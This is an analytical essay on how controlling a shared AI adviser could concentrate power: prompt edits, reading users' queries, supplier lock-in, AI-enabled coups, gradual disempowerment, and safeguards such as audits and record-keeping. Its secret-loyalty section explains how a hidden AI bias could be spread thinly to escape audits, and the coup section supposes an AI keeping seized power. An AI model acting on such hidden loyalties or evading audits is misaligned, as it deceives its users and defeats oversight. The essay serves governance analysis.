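Because xAI's system advised on many subjects, xAI could change its answers about taxes, crime and gender together by editing one line of text. This multiplies a controller's influence, with almost no extra work for each domain. It also made the edits harder to limit to one subject and easier to notice, since an instruction meant for one subject altered answers on others that users were watching. A controller who wants to shift advice on one subject without being noticed might do better with a narrow system.

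Joint advice across domains gives the controller a way to influence decisions that advice on any single domain doesn't. In the city with three projects and two districts, the best plan depends on how many transport points a housing point is worth. Transport engineers can check the transport scores, and housing officials can check theirs, but neither group is responsible for the weight between them or for the value of putting a tram next to new homes. The controller can therefore change the plan by adjusting either number, and no department's experts would recognise it as wrong.

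### Seeing what others ask

A controller who can read the questions learns what decision-makers are planning and what would persuade them. The persuasion model shows how much it can help to know what would persuade them. Suppose the council approves a proposal only if it has at least a 60% chance of being good, but keeps this standard secret, and the controller assumes it is 50%. The controller will design an adviser whose recommendations are right half the time, and the council will reject every proposal. If the controller learns the true standard, it can make the adviser a little stricter and win approval for half of all proposals.

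Logs of past decisions can help an adviser's controller learn what officials believe. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who doesn't know how many defendants are guilty, only that the court convicts 40% of them. If the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely, the prosecutor can infer only that between 20% and 70% of defendants are guilty. An official who types her doubts into a chatbot gives its controller a far better idea of what she believes than her decisions alone would.

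Someone who sees a government's questions in several domains can infer a plan that the questions in any one domain wouldn't reveal. For example, a city might have twelve possible sites for a new district and ask transport questions about four of them and housing questions about three, with only one site in both lists. A company that sees only the transport questions has a one-in-four chance of guessing the site, and one that sees only the housing questions has a one-in-three chance. A company that sees both knows where to buy land. If the questions were about unrelated matters, such as vaccine orders and parking fines, the company would learn two separate secrets but could not combine them to learn more.

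There is little evidence that controllers have used customers' questions this way. The two congressmen who wrote to President Trump asked who could read his chats, which does not show that anyone had used them. Controllers could still plausibly gain influence this way, because many hosted systems keep records and the people who ask the most sensitive questions often have the most power.

### Setting terms or withdrawing service

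A controller can also influence decisions by deciding what customers may use the adviser for, how much they pay and whether they keep it. Withdrawing access can be simple. After the "MechaHitler" episode, xAI temporarily disabled Grok on X to stop the harmful answers, and everyone who relied on the chatbot there lost it at the same time.

The supplier of an AI adviser gains influence because changing suppliers is expensive. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement they call contingent delegation, in which a superior lets a subordinate act without prior approval and can take control back only at some loss to herself. She will intervene only if the subordinate's actions would do her more damage than that loss. A city that depends on an AI adviser is in a similar position. If changing suppliers would cost €1 million, the city will put up with any price rise or inconvenient rule that costs it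 less.

Suppose four departments each use a different supplier. If one supplier leaves, the other departments lend staff, and the disruption costs €1 million. Each supplier can therefore threaten €1 million of damage, or €4 million across all four. If a single supplier serves all four departments and leaves, nobody has staff to spare, and the disruption costs €1.4 million in each department, or €5.6 million in total. The single supplier can therefore threaten €1.6 million more damage than the four separate suppliers combined. If the departments never help each other anyway, the total is four times the cost for one department, which is no more than the four separate suppliers could threaten together.

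The city can also threaten to leave, and a supplier that serves four departments would then lose four contracts. A national government has more leverage than a city because it can regulate the supplier and may be its largest customer. A supplier therefore gains less from being hard to replace when it badly needs the customer.

A supplier can also influence decisions through its terms of use, less visibly than by threatening to leave. If it forbids covert surveillance with its product, it removes an option from every police force that relies on that product. Lazar would count this as governing if the supplier sets and enforces the rules an institution works by. The rule might protect the public from an abusive police chief, but a company would have decided a question that voters may think belongs to their legislature.

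### Replacing people who could object

An organisation's staff check advice and sometimes refuse orders. 80,000 Hours notes that large projects have always needed many people, such as the 130,000 who worked on the Manhattan Project at its peak, and that leaders had to convince them that the work was good, or at least acceptable. A leader with an AI workforce wouldn't need to persuade staff in this way.

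A smaller office would usually be easier to control, because fewer people could expose an illegal order. If each person who knows about the order has an independent 2% chance of exposing it, the chance that all of them keep quiet is 36% in an office of 50 and 90% in an office of five. In practice, these chances aren't independent, since one refusal can encourage others and one punishment can silence them.

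Officials also get much of their own information from their staff. In the model of formal and real authority, replacing a ministry's analysts with an AI adviser lowers E, the chance that the minister knows enough to disagree. She may not notice the loss while the advice is good. If she later wants a second opinion, the analysts who could have given one will have left.

Controlling the AI in several departments gives much more influence than controlling it in one. Suppose an improper plan needs work from three departments, and each has an independent 60% chance of blocking it. The chance that at least one blocks it is 94%. If AI that never objects replaces the staff of one department, that chance falls to 84%. It falls to 60% after a second department and to zero after the third, so each replacement removes more protection than the one before. Three AI systems with different controllers might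 preserve some of this protection, because one controller could have a reason to refuse what another would allow.

This is the most speculative of the routes. Today's systems still need people, and 80,000 Hours illustrates the danger with a story about invented companies in the 2030s. The timing is also very uncertain. In a survey that 80,000 Hours cites, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but their date for the same chance of automating all human occupations was 2116.

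### Secret loyalties

Most of these routes leave something for a customer to notice, such as a new price, an odd answer or an empty office. A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve someone other than its apparent users, and 80,000 Hours suggests that outsiders with weaker AI might find it very hard to detect. It compares such systems to human spies, who appear to do their jobs while furthering someone else's aims. It says secret loyalties may become possible as AI improves, and that advanced systems might even pass them on to their successors.

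In the persuasion models, what decision-makers know about their adviser protects them, and a secret loyalty would undermine that protection. The council that approved 600 proposals knew how its adviser worked, which limited the controller's success. The city that discounted praise for the tram knew what the consultant wanted. If the adviser had a secret loyalty, the decision-maker would be wrong about both how it worked and what its goals were. Covering more domains would then make the adviser more persuasive without giving the city a way to correct for the adviser's bias.

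Breadth would also let the controller spread the bias thinly. Suppose an adviser is normally wrong in 20% of cases, and a secret loyalty adds two mistakes in every hundred. A department that reviews 500 decisions expects about 100 mistakes, give or take 9, so finding 110 wouldn't worry it. Across ten such departments, the controller would still have changed 100 decisions. But someone who reviewed all 5,000 decisions together would expect 1,000 mistakes, give or take 28, and 1,100 would look suspicious. So breadth could hide the loyalty or expose it, depending on whether anyone could compare the departments' records and knew how often an honest adviser would have been wrong.

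## Would influence concentrate or spread, and could concentration last?

If a city finds that its AI adviser is biased, it can switch to another supplier, provided that one is about as good. Every way a developer could turn control of an AI system into influence therefore depends partly on competition. A developer with no close rivals could raise its prices and openly slant its advice, but it would lose customers by doing either if it had twenty.

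### Who could hold the influence

Developers are the obvious candidates to gain influence, because one change to a model alters the advice that all its users get. But many customers deal with another firm, which installs the model and connects it to their records. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) gives the example of Harvey, which uses OpenAI's technology to automate legal research. It also cites a survey in which most companies were designing their software so they could switch models with very little work.

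If changing the model would cost a city €10,000 but replacing the installer, the firm that connected the city's records to it, would cost €1 million, the city can leave the model's developer much more easily than it can leave the installer. Much of the influence then goes to the installer, which often also writes the system prompt.

Governments have powers that no supplier has, such as taxing a company or ordering it to change its product. These powers limit what developers can do, but officials could abuse them. 80,000 Hours warns that closer government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for a company to seize power and easier for officials to do so.

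Ordinary users mostly gain influence over their own affairs. A tenant who cannot afford a lawyer might win a dispute because a chatbot explained her lease. If her landlord then buys a better adviser, she may lose the next dispute, although she still knows more than before.

AI systems themselves could hold influence if their aims diverged from their controllers'. But people can also lose control without an AI gaining it, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues. The paper defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably reach them. Suppose one AI system schedules road repairs and another reroutes buses, and each keeps disrupting the other's plans. The city ends up with bad roads and late buses, but neither system has gained the control that the city lost.

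### Why a few suppliers might dominate

Training a leading model is expensive, but each additional answer costs little to produce. Suppose two developers each spend $1 billion on training, and each answer costs 1 cent to produce. A developer that sells 100 billion answers breaks even at 2 cents each, but one that sells 10 billion has to charge 11 cents. To compete, the smaller developer needs a better product or investors willing to wait for a profit.

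Most customers don't build their own models. In a survey of about 100 Fortune 500 companies that Ide and Talamàs cite, 94% were using existing general-purpose models and 6% were creating specialised ones. Large firms therefore depend on outside developers, though not necessarily on the same one.

User data could widen a developer's lead, because the developer of a popular AI adviser sees more of its mistakes. The benefit may shrink as the data accumulate, as it did with the Dutch population registers. A developer might gain more from data that rivals can't get, such as a government's record of which projects failed and why.

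Developers may also keep their best models to themselves or offer them to only a few customers. 80,000 Hours expects access to become much more limited if AI gets more dangerous or the market less competitive. A developer can have a good reason to limit access, since a model that finds weaknesses in computer systems could help criminals. But this also keeps the model from rivals, and from courts and journalists who might use it to check on the developer.

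### Four months behind

Open-weight models work against this concentration, since anyone with suitable computers can run them. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, up from three months in an earlier estimate. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

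The lag is longer for some abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities and about 7 months in a test of furniture assembly from photographs. The forum post *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't see, and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. On that view, Epoch's four months could be closer to eight. The post also mentions that testing could exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may make the models perform worse than they should.

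Customers have begun to treat open models as real alternatives. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the open model that drew wide attention in January 2025. They think that by August 2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue.

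For many decisions, an adviser that is four months old is good enough. In the example of the transport and housing projects, a slightly better estimate of the benefit of sharing a site usually wouldn't change the plan. But a small lead can matter a lot when companies compete. If two companies want the same land, the one whose adviser finds the site a week earlier gets all of it, and keeps it after its rival's adviser catches up.

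A city that runs an open-weight model on its own computers also keeps its questions from the developer, and the developer can't switch the model off. But the model still has any slant from its training, and whoever runs the city's copy becomes a controller. A small town might have to pay an installer to set up the model. It would then depend on the installer, as in the earlier example of the firm that costs €1 million to replace.

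Low prices also spread access. At about 20 cents a problem for the model, many people who could never hire an analyst could afford one attempt with an agent like Google's, while a wealthy company could afford a million attempts and keep the best. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile of extreme power concentration, told the organisation that rich people will have much more computing power and will turn money into AI labour more efficiently than others can.

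### When AI speeds up AI research

A four-month lag could matter much more if AI did most AI research. Suppose the leading developer automates its research and starts progressing three times as fast, and its rival does the same four months later. By then, the leader is ahead by 12 months of progress at the old pace. If both continue at triple speed, the rival stays four months behind, but the gap between their advisers is three times as large as before.

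If the rival can't automate its research, perhaps because it lacks computers, the lag grows as well. If the leader works at triple speed for a year while the rival works at normal speed, a four-month lead becomes 28 months of progress at the old pace. 80,000 Hours considers such a runaway lead possible but lists reasons it might not happen. The speed-up might be weak or fade quickly, or the cost of AI might shift from training to running models, which could let more companies compete at the frontier.

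Rivals can also copy a leading developer. Selling a model shows them something about what is possible, and the developer's employees can leave for other companies. A developer that sells nothing avoids some of this but gives up revenue and user feedback. To turn its research lead into wide influence over other people's decisions, it would still have to let some of those people use the system, or itself act on the system's advice.

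### Who gains when AI only advises

The distribution of the gains also depends on what the AI may do. In the model by Ide and Talamàs, people work on problems, and each person's knowledge z is the share of problems she can solve alone. When she fails, she can ask somebody who knows more. Each question takes up a fraction h of the helper's time, even if the helper doesn't know the answer. A helper can therefore support

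1 / [h(1 − z)]

workers with knowledge z. In equilibrium, less knowledgeable people do the routine work and more knowledgeable people help them with the exceptions.

AI then arrives as a supply of identical agents, each with the same fixed knowledge. The agents can work on problems and help others if the AI is autonomous, but can only give advice if it isn't. Every firm can rent agents on equal terms, and there are more agents than people can use.

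In one of the cases that Ide and Talamàs plot, h is 0.5, the AI can solve 85% of problems, and people's knowledge is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If each solved problem is worth 1, the model's equations give these earnings:

| | No AI | AI only advises | AI also works alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who can solve nothing alone | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Person who knows as much as the AI | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
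| Person who can solve everything | 1.58 | 1.24 | 2.00 |
| Rent for one AI agent | – | 0 | 0.85 |

A worker who can't solve any problems alone asks for help with every one and takes up half of an agent's time, so one agent can support two such workers. Together, the two workers produce 1.70. If the AI can only advise, spare agents have no other use, so competition pushes the rent for an agent to zero and each worker keeps 0.85. If the AI can also work alone, an agent could produce 0.85 by itself, so the firm has to pay that much to rent it. This leaves 0.85 for the two workers to share.

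Experts fare better when the AI is autonomous than when it only advises. An autonomous agent needs help with 15% of its problems, so an expert who can solve everything can support 13.3 agents. Together they produce 13.3 units of output, and the expert keeps 2 after paying 11.3 to rent the agents. When the AI only advises, she has to work with people instead, and they now cost more because they can get advice from the AI.

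In Ide and Talamàs's model, total output is always higher with autonomous AI, so a government that limits AI to advice gives up some wealth to help the least knowledgeable. They think the model fits studies of customer support and other work in which AI assistants helped less skilled people most. They also show that if computing power became so plentiful that work ran out, everyone who knew less than an autonomous AI would become unemployed. Garicano (2025), in a comment on the model, considers the case where computing is free. AI that only advises then narrows wage gaps, while autonomous AI replaces workers and could eventually leave people with nothing to contribute.

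The model describes wages rather than influence, and its most doubtful assumption is equal access. A sole supplier could keep the rent above zero. If a worker's alternative was the old wage of 0.36, the supplier could take up to 0.49 of the 0.85 and she would still accept. The model therefore supports an optimistic view of AI advice only where several suppliers compete.

### Seizing power with AI

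The most alarming claim is that a small group could gain a large, lasting lead and use it for its own ends without courts, elections, rivals or staff stopping it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that such a group could use AI to seize a state. Coups today need many people to take part or stand aside, and almost none succeed in mature democracies. AI systems that can fight, guard buildings and run offices would remove the need for most of those people.

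Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours describes several ways a group could get control of enough military AI to seize power. A head of state could have the systems trained to obey him personally instead of the law. A developer could give them secret loyalties. A company or country with a strong lead in hacking could take over many systems at once. The force might not have to be large, because a few battalions have sometimes carried out coups by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

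None of these routes works through advice alone, because they require a military to connect AI to weapons and let it act without a person who could refuse. The profile describes one route that depends mostly on thinking, in which a group with vastly better AI uses superhuman strategy and persuasion to convince others to hand over power, but calls it even more like science fiction. Current evidence gives this route little support. The effects of the AI persuaders that beat elite debaters mostly faded within months. A better persuader might do more, but a general asked to surrender an army can also take time to consult colleagues before deciding.

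A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that plotters would have to trust the AI to take power for them, at a time when they couldn't easily use people to control it. If its aims differed from theirs, it could keep the power. Fear of this might deter some plotters, but a reckless one might still go ahead.

### Concentration without a coup

Hadshar thinks power could also become extremely concentrated without an obvious seizure. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, she imagines a United States that still holds elections. Political parties use biased AI systems from large technology companies to help choose candidates, so voters can choose only among people who suit those companies. Nobody has a job, and the candidate who offers the best handouts wins. A small group decides foreign policy and investment.

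Hadshar's argument depends on AI replacing most or all human work. People have influence now partly because they can refuse to work, and nobody can confiscate their ability to do so. An employer who wants a million more workers has to find, train and persuade them, whereas the owner of a capable AI could copy it. She says that if AI stayed at its present level, she would worry about moderate concentration of the kind seen before, but not very much about extreme concentration.

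Wealth might concentrate influence further. 80,000 Hours notes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%, but suggests that a country or company with a monopoly on advanced AI might outgrow everyone else. How long the monopoly would have to last depends on how much faster its holder grows. A country that starts with a quarter of world output and grows 10% a year relative to everyone else would need about 60 years to reach 99%. If its output doubled each year relative to everyone else's, it would need just over eight years.

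A short lead isn't enough for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose two countries with equal output both start to double it every year, but one starts four months earlier. Once both are growing, the leader will stay 26% richer. To pull further ahead, it would have to keep everyone else from using similar AI, for example by controlling the supply of chips.

The profile lists biased AI advisers among the causes of concentration, along with secrecy, rapid change and manipulation. All of these could keep people from understanding what is happening and working together against it, but the profile says this probably wouldn't lead to extreme concentration by itself. A biased adviser would do more harm if its controller already had money or soldiers, because it could delay the people who might object.

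### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could gradually lose power to AI without any plot or sudden jump in AI ability. In their view, economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well because people deliberately steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without human work and thought. A state that let its people starve, for example, would lose its taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over the work, this dependence on people disappears, and deliberate steering gets harder too.

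Taxes are the clearest example. If workers pay 80% of a government's taxes, a strike by a quarter of them threatens 20% of its revenue. If AI companies come to pay most of the taxes and the workers' share falls to 8%, the same strike threatens only 2%. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to "rentier states", which rely on income such as oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens. The comparison suggests only a tendency. Norway stayed democratic after it grew rich on oil, although its democracy was already well established.

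Politicians might still pass the laws but increasingly ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Their real authority would shrink while their formal authority stayed the same, as in the official's case, but no one controlling the AI would have to gain what they lost. Even if each politician followed sensible advice, the laws could become so complicated that voters couldn't tell what to object to.

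Kulveit and colleagues also explain why one institution might not make up for the failure of another. If people lose their wages, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would solve the economic problem, but people would have less leverage over the government because they would depend on it for their income and it would no longer depend on their taxes.

The argument is weaker where it relies on competition. A company that insists on human judgement may lose its customers to a faster one. A country that does the same might grow more slowly, but it can protect its markets and survive for decades unless a stronger country attacks it. Voters could reasonably accept some lost income to keep people in important jobs. Kulveit and colleagues expect pressure from military and economic rivals to make this difficult, which is plausible for armies but much less plausible for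 schools or courts.

The argument also depends on AI doing the work. If AI only advises, governments still need people to collect taxes, teach children and carry out orders, and those people keep their leverage. In the wage model, too, the least knowledgeable people are better off when AI only advises. A country that uses AI only for advice would therefore keep much of the protection that Kulveit and colleagues fear losing, provided that people still examine the advice.

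### Why concentration isn't yet catastrophe

Even a world in which three companies advise every government could be tolerable, or at least repairable. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, require a separate argument for each step towards a catastrophe. They count disempowerment as permanent only if humanity loses both meaningful influence over its future and any realistic way to regain it. Delegating decisions doesn't by itself show that both are lost, because people may still have the right to decide, other systems to switch to, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

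Hadshar's profile gives two reasons why whoever gains a lead might use it for narrow ends: people willing to seize power are likely to have other bad traits, and secure rulers have no reason to keep their promises. It concedes that the winners might be well-meaning, that AI could make everyone rich, and that a single developer would not be tempted by a race to neglect safety, but it finds these points not very convincing. A controller may also serve narrow ends without being wicked. The changes to Grok that matched Elon Musk's complaints show how easily an owner can treat his own opinions as corrections.

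The last step requires every safeguard to fail. Suppose courts, voters, rivals and staff each have a 30% chance of failing to stop an abuse. If the failures are independent, all four fail less than 1% of the time. Now suppose all four consult the same adviser, and there is a 10% chance that it misleads them all at once. Even if each safeguard still fails 30% of the time overall, the chance that all four fail rises to about 10%, roughly twelve times as high.

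The safeguards also work at different speeds. An employee may see an abuse the same day, while a rival might need months, a court case can take years and an election may be four years away. A four-month lead could end before a court hears the first witness. That delay is much less worrying if the leader gained only a few good contracts, which a court can cancel, than if the leader used those months to replace the judges.

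### Advice without force, money or office

Advice can change a decision only if someone with the power to decide accepts it. That can be enough to sway a vote. The proxy adviser ISS, for example, influenced shareholders' votes on executives' pay without any authority over the companies. But shareholders could ignore ISS without penalty, and nobody has shown that it could have persuaded them to give up their right to vote.

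In Chile, Project Cybersyn's team gained influence by running the telex network, but that influence couldn't stop the army from overthrowing the government. The officers had force and didn't need the team's advice or permission.

Someone who starts with only good advice can try to turn it into other kinds of power. For example, a company that used private advice to buy land could spend the profit on lobbyists. Each exchange needs another person to cooperate, such as a landowner who sells too cheaply or a minister who agrees to a meeting. These exchanges become harder as more people get good advisers of their own, because the landowner, for instance, can ask an open-weight model why a stranger suddenly wants to buy her field.

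Officials can also choose to let an AI adviser act directly, without anyone deceiving or threatening them. A ministry that has followed its recommendations for three years might connect it to the payment system to save time, and a police force might let it assign patrols. The AI's controller then no longer needs to persuade an official each time, because the AI can act until somebody disconnects it.

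## What could keep the influence of a shared adviser in check?

Disconnecting an adviser limits its influence, but users lose the good advice along with the bad. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes less drastic measures for superintelligent advisers. Developers could shape what advice the systems will give, and society could widen access to them.

### Shaping the advice and widening access

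Suppose a minister asks how to delay an election she expects to lose. One adviser might draft a plan, while another might refuse and help only with aims that benefit the public. An adviser might also flatter her or encourage her to question her views. MacAskill and Moorhouse think early work on model specifications, the documents in which developers describe how a model should behave, could set norms that carry over to superintelligent advisers.

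A specification could require the adviser to benefit the public and to refuse requests that conflict with that aim. This would make it harder for a decision-maker to use the adviser to seize power, but it wouldn't restrain whoever writes the specification, who would gain influence over every user at once. People also disagree about what benefits the public. Few voters would mind if an adviser refused to help delay an election, but one that refused to help cut a welfare payment would be taking a side in ordinary politics.

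Wider access makes it harder to gain influence in a different way, by keeping the best advice for oneself. An opposition party or a newspaper with an equally good adviser could work out what the minister's plan would really do. MacAskill and Moorhouse would still withhold some dangerous knowledge, such as how to design a biological weapon.

Dangerous questions are hard to filter out because harmless ones can have the same answer. A water company deciding where to put a sensor might ask from which point a contaminant would reach the most homes, and a poisoner would want to know the same thing. Suppose one question in 100,000 is dangerous, and a filter blocks 95% of the dangerous questions and 0.5% of the others. Out of 10 million questions, it would block 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 50,000 harmless ones. A developer could unlock the blocked answers for users it has verified, but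 it would then decide who deserves them. A filter also offers little protection on an open-weight model, because users can remove it.

Developers sometimes withhold a whole model instead. Anthropic limited its Mythos model to trusted partners such as big technology companies and banks, and had added 150 organisations by June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). An executive order that month encouraged developers to give the US government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before releasing a model. The period was 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

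A month of early access to a model lets a power company fix its weaknesses before criminals can look for them. But a general model can also answer questions about land prices and rival bids, so early access could bring other advantages too. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocates asked President Trump to publish the framework for this early access. Outsiders can't check what limits the framework puts on officials' use of the models until they can read it.

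Agreements on access may be easier to reach before anyone knows who will lead. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power to a 20% chance of all of it, so they could agree in advance to share the benefits. A country that had already won would no longer have this reason to share.

### Published rules and notice of changes

If a developer promises in its published rules that its adviser will be neutral about suppliers, but the adviser keeps recommending the developer's own products, customers have grounds to complain or leave. Published system prompts help even more, because outsiders can run a model with the old and new prompts and compare the answers, much as the New York Times did with Grok. But a prompt doesn't reveal a slant that comes from training. Readers can also misjudge a prompt's effects. The lines that xAI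 blamed for Grok's praise of Hitler looked like instructions about style.

Advance notice protects customers against sudden changes to the system. A city could keep 200 old questions whose answers its staff have checked, put them to the new version, and examine any answers that differ. A notice rule needs an exception for urgent repairs, because requiring 30 days' notice for every change would force a supplier to leave a harmful mistake in place for a month.

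Neither measure stops a controller who influences people openly. In the example of the 1,000 planning proposals, the council knew exactly how the adviser worked, and the controller still got 600 approved.

Customers might also want a say in the rules. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) distinguish six levels of public control. They favour panels of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, who study and discuss a question before deciding.

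| Level | Who decides the rules |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer alone |
| 1 | A panel makes recommendations, which the developer interprets |
| 2 | A panel writes rules that apply unless the developer vetoes or amends them by a set procedure |
| 3 | A panel writes binding rules |
| 4 | The developer also commits in advance to start a binding process when a certain event occurs |
| 5 | Public bodies also decide when and how to hold such processes |

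Real examples have given the public little power. In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project, a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for an AI system. Anthropic trained a research model on these principles but used only one clause from them in training a model it deployed. The project is closest to level 1. Higher levels carry their own risk, as Ovadya and colleagues acknowledge, because a badly informed panel could bind a developer to a bad rule.

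### Audits for hidden bias

An auditor can test how the adviser behaves by asking it pairs of questions that differ in a single detail. For example, the auditor could submit two bids for a road contract, then submit them again with the companies' names swapped. If the adviser recommends the same company both times, the name has probably affected its answer.

Outside tests have measured how xAI's edits changed Grok's political answers and have found a leftward lean in most other major chatbots. These slants were open, and the tests weren't designed to find a bias that somebody had tried to hide, so the results are little evidence that an audit would catch a secret loyalty.

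An auditor who asks random questions can miss a rare bias. If an adviser slants one answer in 1,000, an auditor who asks 5,000 random questions has a 99% chance of getting at least one slanted answer. If it slants one in a million, perhaps only those about a particular merger, the chance is 0.5%. The auditor must also recognise the slant, which is hard because a single odd answer looks much like an honest mistake.

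Auditors could search more efficiently if they saw the training data, the system prompts and the logs of past questions. But this access would expose the developer's trade secrets and let one more outsider see what decision-makers are planning.

### Two suppliers

A second supplier makes it easier for a city to leave the first and can help expose a slant. Suppose two advisers examine the same 500 decisions and honestly disagree about 50. If the first adviser's controller then secretly changes ten answers they had agreed on, the advisers will disagree about 60 decisions, and an official can look for the ten among those 60 instead of among all 500.

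Errors that both advisers share never appear on that list, so the city could mistake the advisers' agreement for confirmation. Such errors are common even among models from different companies. Using two suppliers therefore protects a city better against one dishonest controller than against a shared mistake. To catch shared mistakes, the city could replace one of the two AI advisers with an engineer or a simple statistical model.

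The city would also pay for two contracts and let two companies see its questions. It could send transport questions to one and housing questions to the other so that each learned less, but then neither could advise on the two together or check the other's work.

Competition might not make the advisers more honest either. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that users in an open market will prefer honest and reliable models. But in Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude, users more often gave a thumbs-up to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or actions.

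### Keeping data apart

A company that sees a city's transport questions but not its housing questions can't combine the two to guess where the city will build. Keeping data apart also limits what officials can do, because a government that can search tax, health and police records together can learn far more about an opponent than it could from any one of them.

Joint advice needs information from several departments, but often not people's names. To choose a site for a tram and new homes, the transport department could share the number of trips from each neighbourhood instead of each person's travel record. Rough data might have been enough in the example with two sites, where an inaccurate estimate often led to the same plan. Departments would still need to be careful with small groups, because a total for a street with one household would reveal that household's trips.

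The US Privacy Act requires federal agencies to sign a written agreement before they compare their records by computer for some purposes, such as checking who qualifies for benefits. These agreements slow down useful matches as well as abusive ones. In *Artificial intelligence* (2026), GAO, Congress's audit office, calls on the White House budget office to address privacy-related gaps in newer federal guidance.

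### Staff who can disagree

In the model of formal and real authority, the adviser gets its way less often when the official learns the facts herself. The easiest way to encourage this is to tell staff to check. The Department of the Interior (2026) requires people to validate the accuracy of AI output and warns that a model's biases are hard to detect and remove. But an official who receives 400 recommendations a week and has time to examine 20 can't follow such a rule properly.

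A city could instead give its staff time to examine a sample of decisions. If it makes 1,000 decisions a year, staff might write down their own answer to one in twenty before seeing the advice. At ten hours each, those 50 decisions would take 500 hours, or about a third of one person's working year. The staff would keep their skills, and the city would learn where they and the adviser disagree. The city could still use the advice before making the final decision.

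Financial incentives and immediate feedback would probably help only partly. Participants in Shaw and Nave's experiment had both and still followed most of the wrong advice they consulted.

### Preserving questions and answers

If officials save their prompts and the answers, a court or a later government can find out what the adviser recommended. This can help people correct a bad decision, though it can't prevent one when it is made. The risk of being found out may also deter whoever controls the adviser from misusing it.

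In August 2026, the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) instructed US federal agencies on when AI material counts as a federal record. Using a chatbot doesn't create a record by itself. The agency should consider, among other things, whether it relied on the material in a decision, shared it with others or put it into its own systems. Text that stays only on the chatbot company's servers isn't necessarily a record.

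These rules can miss some of the adviser's influence. In one of the National Archives' examples, an employee asks an AI system early questions for a white paper, then changes the paper's focus and never shares or uses the answers. The exchange is probably not a record. But if the answers persuaded her to change the focus, nobody could find that out later. Agencies may also destroy some "intermediary" records once they have produced the next document, so a reader might be unable to compare the AI's draft with the version an official signed.

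FedScoop notes that agencies decide for themselves when an exchange becomes a record. The guidance also doesn't cover the president's chats, which are the subject of Raskin and Garcia's letter and fall under a separate law.

Keeping every exchange would close these gaps, but officials might then stop asking frank questions. A complete record of a government's doubts would also be very valuable to a spy. An independent archive could reduce both problems by sealing the logs for several years and letting a court open them sooner.

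### What the law requires

Legislators wrote most of the new AI laws with accidents and misuse in mind. The table lists the main rules that bear on a shared adviser.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models | In force | Accidents and misuse, with some attention to manipulation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Accidents and misuse |
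| California SB 813 | Takes effect in January 2027, with criteria due by 2028 | Auditors' competence and independence |
| California AB 1405 | Registry due by 2029 | Auditors' independence |
| White House accord | Signed, but voluntary | Accidents and misuse |
| US federal buying rules | In force until December 2027 | Political slant in models that agencies buy |
| US federal records guidance | In force | Evidence of what advice officials used |

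The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, inform companies that build on them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show compliance lists harmful manipulation among these risks. The rules therefore cover some influence over decisions, but they treat it as a product-safety problem. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue that this approach leaves the concentration of power comparatively unexamined. The duties would not prevent one developer from becoming the only adviser to all 27 EU governments.

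California and New York rely mainly on developers to disclose their own risks, while Illinois also requires independent audits, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Illinois is the first US state to require them, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement applies to frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation, or 0.2% of that revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

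The Illinois law concerns what the law firm Wilson Sonsini describes as potentially "catastrophic risks". The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law, so a developer that quietly slanted its advice on bus routes could pass the audit. A provision more relevant to private advice requires developers to regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Officials could learn something from these summaries about systems that nobody outside the company can consult.

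California's two laws could make audits for hidden bias more trustworthy, but neither requires anyone to carry them out. SB 813 requires a state agency to develop criteria for approving independent auditors. An approved auditor may accept payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result (GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026)). An auditor who wants to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. AB 1405 bars auditors from seeking a job with a company while they audit it, and it will require anyone who sells certain audits to register (CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026)).

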